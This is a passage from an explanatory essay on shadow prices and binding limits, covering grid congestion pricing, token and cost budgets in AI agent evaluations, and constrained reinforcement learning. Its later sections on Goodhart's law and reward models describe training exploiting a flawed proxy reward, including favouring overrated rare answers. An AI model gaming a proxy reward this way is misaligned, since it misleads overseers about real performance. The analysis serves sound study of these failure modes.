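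Berkeley Lab's *Congestion levels on existing infrastructure* (2025) maps both how often each part of the American grid binds and the sum of its shadow prices. That sum is $5,000 per MW for a line that binds for 1,000 hours at $5 per MW, and also for one that binds for 10 hours at $500. Understating either line's capacity by 1 MW all year would therefore cost about $5,000.

Most shadow prices are modest. *2025 Annual Violation Relaxation Limit Analysis* (Harris, 2025) reports that they mostly fall between $0 and $100 per MW in the day-ahead market of the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which serves the central United States. They vary more in real time, when conditions change unexpectedly and generators have only five minutes to adjust. At $100 per MW, understating a line's capacity by 10 MW for an hour costs $1,000. In Texas the shadow price can reach $4,500 on a 345-kilovolt line, and the same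 error would cost $45,000.

If the Texas grid operator had set every binding limit 1% too low in 2024, the first-order loss would have been about $19 million. This is 1% of the value of congestion that year, which Potomac Economics puts at about $1.9 billion by multiplying the flow over each binding constraint by its shadow price. The day-ahead and real-time markets each give about $1.9 billion, but the two figures shouldn't be added together because they cover largely the same congestion. The true loss would probably have been larger than $19 million because shadow prices tend to rise as limits tighten. The calculation also assumes that generators' offers reflect their costs.

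The $1.9 billion is mostly money that customers pay above what generators receive, and the market passes it on to the holders of congestion rights, so it is not itself a loss. Grid Strategies' *Transmission Congestion in the U.S.* puts the national total above $12 billion for 2024, which would make the loss from the same 1% error about $120 million. This total is less reliable because the consultancy extrapolated from the organised markets to the rest of the country in proportion to peak demand.

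#### Limits that operators can exceed

Most of these limits can be relaxed. SPP's software enforces a transmission limit unless its shadow price would exceed $1,500 per MW, in which case the software relaxes the limit and uses $1,500 as the price. In 2024 this happened 37,891 times in the real-time market, counting each constraint in each five-minute interval separately, and 234 times in the hourly day-ahead market. These figures exclude constraints that SPP manages jointly with a neighbouring operator.

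The day-ahead software also recorded 66 breaches of limits on phase shifters, devices that steer the flow of power, while the equipment was offline. These breaches had a shadow price of zero and no effect on the solution, and Harris leaves them out of the 234. Including them would have raised the count by more than a quarter without adding to the cost of an error.

The number of breaches also depends on the penalty. SPP reran 40 days of real-time operation with five other penalty schedules, three of which appear below. A breach is one constraint exceeding its limit in one five-minute interval, and settlement cost is the average per interval.

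| Penalty per MW | Breaches | Settlement cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 (current) | 14,298 | $83,180 |
| $750, rising to $1,500 for larger overloads | 20,095 | $79,699 |
| $3,000, rising to $4,000 | 13,004 | $116,511 |
| $2,000, rising to $10,000 | 15,638 | $176,096 |

Doubling the penalty to $3,000 reduced breaches by 9% but raised the settlement cost by 40%. None of the five schedules reduced both, and SPP recommended keeping the penalty at $1,500.

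Texas sets its maximum shadow prices between $2,800 and $5,251 per MW, depending on the type of constraint. Flows exceeded constraint limits for 290 constraint-hours in 2024, compared with an average of 979 over the previous four years. Most of the overloads were no more than 5% above the limit, but the market priced them like severe ones. Potomac Economics would prefer a price that rises with the overload, since a small overload is less risky. It proposed such a rule but withdrew it in 2022 for lack of support.

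### Why no general frequency exists

Whether an optimum counts as a boundary optimum can depend on how the problem is written. Suppose the farmer with a = 1.5 can plant beyond the end of her field, but incurs a penalty of 49.5 times the square of the excess. Her best choice is now 1.005, which is an interior optimum because the gradient of welfare minus the penalty is zero there. A count of boundary optima would therefore exclude it.

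The distinction matters for very small errors. Planting 0.001 less than the best amount loses 0.00005, a tenth of the loss at a hard limit. But planting 0.1 less loses 0.053, almost as much as the 0.055 lost at a hard limit. An interior optimum next to a steep penalty therefore behaves like a boundary optimum unless the error is smaller than the width of the narrow region where the penalty applies.

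The modeller also decides which constraints to include. The Texas grid has thousands of transmission constraints, and ERCOT activates only some of them at any time to keep the calculation manageable. An inactive constraint cannot bind in the operator's solution, whatever happens on the line. The paper on linear demand assumes that some consumers buy nothing at any relevant price, which keeps one of the model's constraints slack throughout.

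Nobody seems to have measured how often optimisation problems in general have a boundary optimum, and it isn't clear what a representative sample would be. One family's weekly shopping and a five-minute dispatch of the Texas grid each count as one problem, but there are far more shopping problems, and far more money depends on each dispatch. The available counts also come from settings that people had a reason to study. Economists study zeros in scanner data because zeros spoil their estimates, and market monitors study congestion because customers pay for it.

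Closeness to a switch is the least well measured of the three, although it is often easy to calculate. When a solver leaves a variable at zero, it can usually also report how much more valuable that variable would have to be to enter the solution. For the investor who is half as averse to risk and holds only the five better funds, each of the other five would need another 0.06 percentage points of expected return. If her estimates have a standard error of 4 percentage points, she has no good reason to believe that those five weights should be zero.

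## Resource-limited AI tasks

Grid operators publish shadow prices because their software calculates them. Someone who gives an AI system a budget of computing, time or money gets no such figure, but can estimate one by running the same tasks with different budgets. If the success rate is still rising at the budget limit, the budget binds, and its shadow price is the slope of the success rate with respect to the budget at that point.

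Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An agent here is a language model that runs commands or searches the web in many steps. It can use millions of tokens on one task, so testers usually stop each run at some limit.

### What more tokens buy

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured success over a wide range of token budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, they ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score. The table compares other testers' typical budget with the larger one used in this study. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the gain for each tenfold increase in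 tokens.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
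| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's score rose by 1.3 points when the token budget grew by a little more than a third. Per tenfold increase in the budget, that gain is almost as large as FrontierMath's.

If success on FrontierMath rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget, another 100,000 tokens add about 0.5 points at a budget of 1 million and 0.05 points at 10 million. The multiplier per token falls as the budget grows, but at either budget, having 10% fewer tokens or wasting 10% of them lowers success by about 0.5 points. These figures are rough, because the test used only twelve FrontierMath problems and McFadyen and colleagues report an average gain of 11.7 ± 11.0 points.

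Whether the budget binds also depends on the model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later ones generally kept improving up to larger budgets. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two were the oldest, which seems to have reached the limit of its ability, and the newest, which had already completed most of the attack.

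When the models weren't told whether their answers were correct, 34.5% of TerminalBench runs reached the token limit, compared with 5.8% of FrontierMath runs and no HealthBench runs. The testers' software stopped the other runs because the model had submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. A higher token limit alone would therefore have changed nothing for 94% of these FrontierMath runs.

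On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens, so an error about the limit makes practically no difference there unless it is very large. But splitting the same total budget into ten separate attempts, instead of one long run, raised the share of tasks with at least one above-median answer from 50% to 78%. To benefit, a user must be able to recognise a good answer among the ten. So even when the multiplier for one long run is near zero, the tokens may still have a better use.

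The curves cannot fall, because they credit each run with its best answer so far. McFadyen and colleagues also scored runs by their first or last answer, and success fell on most benchmarks. It fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. For a user who sees only the last answer, the best budget may therefore be an interior optimum, beyond which longer runs give worse answers.

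#### One task and many tasks

A single task often requires a minimum budget for success. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the attack task The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A user who wants only the finished attack gains nothing from raising the limit from 10 to 11 million tokens. The average success rate over many tasks with different minimums rises smoothly with budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

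Because longer tasks need more tokens, the token limit also affects estimates of how long a task an AI system can handle. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. If the relationship is a power law, raising the limit by 1% lengthens the horizon by about 0.65%.

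AISI kept the 2.5-million limit for some measurements even though it knew the limit understated what models could do. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate their time horizons.

Time limits can bind too. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) gave agents up to 32 times the standard time for TerminalBench tasks. The agents ran in two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. With OpenAI's models, the Codex harness scored much higher than Terminus-2 in the standard time, but most of the gap disappeared when both had longer, so the extra time helped the slower Terminus-2 more. Once an agent's score had stopped rising with time, more time did not recover the tasks it had failed.

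### Agents that leave their budget unspent

An agent can stop long before its limit even when further use of its resources could have improved the result. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents hard limits on the number of web searches and page visits per question in BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that take persistence to find. A standard agent using Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro answered 10.3% of questions correctly when limited to 10 searches and 10 page visits. With limits of 100, it answered 12.6% correctly but made only 14 searches on average. Raising the limits further brought no improvement.

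Displaying the remaining budget after every step raised accuracy to 12.8% with a limit of 10, about the same as the standard agent's 12.6% with a limit of 100. The differences are small, and the 12.6% is uncertain by 1.2 points. The results are clearer for a more elaborate agent that plans its searches, checks its answers and starts again if it has budget left. It answered 24.6% correctly with a limit of 100. When it stopped at the first answer that passed its own check, accuracy fell to 18.7%.

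Those last two results reflect an execution error, since the agent lost 5.9 points by stopping early with budget unspent. Raising the standard agent's limit tenfold gained only 2.3 points. A multiplier estimated from a wasteful agent measures how much that agent would gain from more of the resource, which can be far less than the resource is worth. The envelope theorem's formula, by contrast, assumes that the optimiser already makes the best use of what it has.

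An optimiser could also misallocate its budget slightly, for example between searching and reading pages. Near the best allocation, this error has only a second-order effect, like the household's misjudged weight. That result doesn't apply to the choice between one long run and ten short ones, because the two options are too far apart.

### A $300 limit on open problems

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) asked AI systems to prove or disprove 68 open conjectures posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The systems had to write their proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. Each system had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and four other models resolved none.

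The fact that every unsuccessful attempt ran out of budget does not prove that the budget binds. An agent that keeps trying until its money is gone will exhaust any budget, even on a problem it could never solve.

With further attempts included, Astra resolved five conjectures at a total cost of over $220,000. A $300 limit does seem to have mattered for the three additional conjectures, since it would have stopped even the cheapest successful attempts on them, which cost $363, $405 and $617.

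Comparing five resolved conjectures with two still does not give the slope of results against spending. Epoch AI, which ran the tests, warns in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that the additional attempts had larger budgets, varied agent set-ups and different numbers of tries per problem. Two of the three additional conjectures were resolved in only one of three attempts, so a fresh start may have helped as much as the extra money. Another 56 conjectures remained unresolved after two to five attempts each, 172 in all, so extra spending on this scale produced no results for most of the list.

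An accounting error provides a better comparison. Astra's prices were not yet public, so the testers used those of an older model, which were about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. One attempt that went past $300 disproved a conjecture at a true cost of $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it from the score. Extending the unfinished attempts beyond $300 cost about $17,000 and produced one more resolution, compared with about $10,000 per resolution up to $300.

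This comparison keeps the model and set-up fixed, but it depends on a single success. The agent could also see its remaining budget, but the display showed about $140 left when the agent had actually spent $300. It might have worked differently if it had known it was about to run out.

The 72-hour limit almost certainly had a multiplier of zero, because the two successful attempts spent about $15 an hour, and at that rate even $560 lasts only 37 hours. A mistaken limit of 60 hours would have changed nothing, whereas the mistake about prices cost thousands of dollars.

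By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had resolved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. So AI could solve some conjectures that Astra had repeatedly failed to solve, but the reason could just as easily be a different system or method as a larger budget.

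We cannot infer from these measurements how often budgets bind in AI work generally, because researchers choose difficult benchmarks. Easy ones no longer distinguish between models, and difficult tasks are the ones where extra computing is most likely to help. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct a paragraph will rarely come close to a limit.

### Policies as points in a polytope

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The standard model is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, which earns a reward and determines the probability of each possible next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

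The total reward is a complicated function of these probabilities, because an action now affects which states the agent reaches later. It becomes linear if we describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. This is the policy's occupancy measure,

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at turn t).

If R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, the expected total reward is the sum of η(s, a)R(s, a) over all states and actions.

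With finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope. Its vertices come from deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. Since the reward is linear in the occupancies, some optimal policy is at a vertex. The constraints that bind there require occupancies to be nonnegative. With 100 states and five actions in each, at least 400 of a deterministic policy's 500 occupancies are zero.

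Suppose a robot can work in one of two rooms. A turn of work earns 1 in room A and 1.2 in room B. The robot starts in A, and moving takes one turn and earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, working in A forever is worth 10, while moving at once and then working in B is worth 9 × 1.2 = 10.8, so the best policy is to move.

Working one more turn in A before moving would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 10.8 = 10.72, which is 0.08 less than moving at once. That gap is the multiplier on the constraint that the occupancy of work in A cannot be negative. If the designer overrates work in A by 0.07 per turn, the robot still moves and loses nothing, but if she overrates it by 0.09, the robot never leaves and loses 0.8. This loss is almost nine times the error because the robot repeats the mistake every turn.

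Execution errors have no such threshold. If the robot has a 1% chance each turn of leaving room B by accident, it loses 0.20. With a 0.1% chance, it loses 0.021, about a tenth as much.

A mistake about how the world works can act like an error in the objective, even when it looks like an error in the constraint. The robot can follow the same policies whatever the designer believes, and her mistake only changes how good those policies look. Suppose she believes that the door between the rooms opens on only 60% of tries, when in fact it always opens. Moving still looks better than staying, so there is no loss. If she puts the chance below about 56%, the robot stays and loses 0.8.

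A finite problem like this one always has an optimum on the boundary, so counting how often such optima occur would be uninformative. Designers can change this by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. If the bonus makes the agent take every action with some positive probability, the optimum moves into the interior of the polytope.

### When more optimisation lowers true reward

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues used the polytope to explain why training on a proxy often helps at first and then does harm. They treated the proxy and the true reward as two directions in the space of occupancy measures. If the angle between them is below 90 degrees, a step from the interior in the proxy's direction raises both. When training reaches a face of the polytope, it can continue only along that face, and the new direction may lower the true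 reward.

The effect can occur in two dimensions on a unit square. Let the true reward be x − 0.2y and the proxy x + 0.2y, and start from the centre. Following the proxy's gradient leads to the right-hand edge at (1, 0.6) and raises the true reward from 0.4 to 0.88. From there, only moving up the edge raises the proxy further, and the true reward falls to 0.8 at (1, 1). The maximum true reward is 1, at (1, 0).

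Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimising a proxy reward first raises and then lowers the true reward in simulated environments, including small grids, trees and randomly generated decision processes. For each environment they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy more and more strongly. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

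This percentage depends on how they generated the proxies, some of which were almost unrelated to the true reward. It also differs from the share of proxies that cause a loss, because a policy can improve throughout training and still end at the wrong vertex. A proxy close enough to the true reward leads to the right vertex and causes no loss.

They also derived a rule for when to stop. The designer supplies an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the gain in the proxy per unit of distance moved through the polytope falls below

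sin θ × the length of the proxy's reward vector,

where the length counts only directions in which policies can differ. In the square, the angle is 22.6 degrees and the threshold is 0.39. Along the edge the proxy rises at only 0.2 per unit of distance, so training stops at (1, 0.6), before the true reward falls.

The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as any reward within the angle θ could fall, even though most of the others would still rise. If the proxy in the square had been exactly right, stopping at the edge would have lost 0.08, the same as the fall it prevented. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. If the true angle is larger than θ, the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward won't fall.

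They relate their results to experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who trained language models on an imperfect reward model and compared the results with a "gold standard". Performance again rose and then fell. It fell less when the reward model was larger or had more training data.

### Limits on safety costs

Designers sometimes add a constraint because they don't trust the reward to prevent harm. In constrained reinforcement learning, each action also has a cost, such as a risk of injury, and the expected total cost must stay below a limit. The cost is linear in the occupancy measure, so the limit cuts the polytope with a plane.

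Suppose people are present in room B, and each turn of work there adds one unit of risk. Moving to B for good has a discounted risk of 9, and staying in A has none. If the limit is 6, the robot's best plan is to move with probability two thirds and otherwise stay in A, which gives an expected reward of 10.53. The multiplier is 0.8/9, or 0.089 per unit of risk.

This limit applies only on average. In two thirds of runs the robot takes 9 units of risk, which is above the limit, and in the rest it takes none. A designer who wants to cap the risk in every run needs a different constraint.

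If she mistakenly sets the limit at 5 instead of 6, the loss is 0.089. If she sets it at 7, the reward rises by 0.089, but the expected risk exceeds the true limit by 1. The damage then depends on how harmful the extra risk is, just as the damage from overdrawing a budget or trespassing depends on the penalty. A limit above 9 does not bind.

Errors in measuring the risk are harder to notice. If the designer's estimates are 5% too low, the robot takes 6.3 units of risk while appearing to take 6. If the estimates are half the true figures, moving every time appears to have a risk of 4.5, well below the limit, although the true risk is 9.

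Instead of limiting risk, the designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each unit of risk. With the right penalty, the best plan under the limit also maximises the reward minus the penalty, but so do many other plans, because the problem is linear. The robot always moves and takes 9 units of risk if the penalty is 0.08 per unit, but never moves if it is 0.10. No fixed penalty reliably produces a risk of 6, whereas a small error in a hard limit changes the plan only slightly.

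Many training methods therefore adjust the penalty as they go, raising it when the measured cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. If training settles, the average penalty estimates the multiplier. A value near zero would indicate that the safety limit had not bound, and a clearly positive one would indicate how much reward was lost to it. No one seems to have compiled such values to show how often safety limits bind.

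### Limits on divergence from a reference model

Developers also train language models on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a reward model that predicts their choices, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model is only a proxy for those preferences, developers often discourage the language model from moving far from a reference model, usually the version before this training. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also gave the household's loss from a wrong weight.

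With r as the reward model's score and D as the divergence, the developer can maximise the average of r subject to D ≤ K, or maximise the average of r minus βD. In both cases the best probability of each answer is proportional to

(its probability under the reference model) × e^(r/β).

With a hard limit K on divergence, β is the multiplier, the gain in average score per unit of extra divergence. A developer who uses a penalty instead chooses β directly and finds out afterwards how much divergence it produces.

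Suppose the scores of the reference model's answers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With a limit of K, the largest possible gain in the average score is √(2K), and the multiplier is 1/√(2K). If K is 2, the gain is 2 and the multiplier is 0.5. If the developer mistakenly sets K to 1.9, the gain falls to about 1.949, a first-order loss of about 0.05.

Here a slightly wrong penalty changes the choice only slightly, because the divergence limit has a curved edge. Lowering the penalty from 0.5 to 0.49 raises the divergence only from 2 to 2.08. Inflated scores still affect the outcome differently under a hard limit than under a fixed penalty. If the reward model multiplies every score by 1.1, a model under the hard limit gives the same answers as before, but under a fixed penalty of 0.5 the divergence rises from 2 to 2.42.

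Because the constraint boundary is curved, small, well-behaved errors in the objective cause only second-order losses. Suppose the reward model adds a normally distributed error that is unrelated to the true score and has a standard deviation one tenth as large. With a divergence limit of 2, the average true score falls by 0.01. If the error is ten times smaller, the loss is a hundred times smaller, at 0.0001.

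A divergence limit protects much less against a large overestimate of a rare answer. Suppose the reference model gives a certain kind of answer once in a million times. Raising its frequency to 1% requires a divergence of only 0.08. If the reward model overrates these answers by 1,000, this change raises the average score by 10. With normally distributed scores, the same divergence could raise it by only 0.4. So training would favour the overrated answers even under a very tight limit.

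In practice, a hard limit on divergence from the reference model almost always binds when training maximizes the reward model's score. Without the limit, training would concentrate on the highest-scoring answer to each question, which is usually very far from the reference model. Relaxing the limit may affect true welfare quite differently. Suppose true welfare is d − d²/10, where d is the square root of the divergence. It peaks at d = 5, and a limit slightly above or below the peak causes only a second-order loss, even if the reward model's score is still rising steeply. Beyond the peak, relaxing the limit reduces true welfare.

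We therefore can't tell from a published value of β whether relaxing the limit would produce anything of value. Values of β also can't be compared between projects, because the scale of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. Doubling every score and β together leaves the trained model unchanged. To estimate the multiplier that matters, a developer would have to train models with several limits and have people judge the answers, much as AISI's researchers ran the same tasks with different token budgets.
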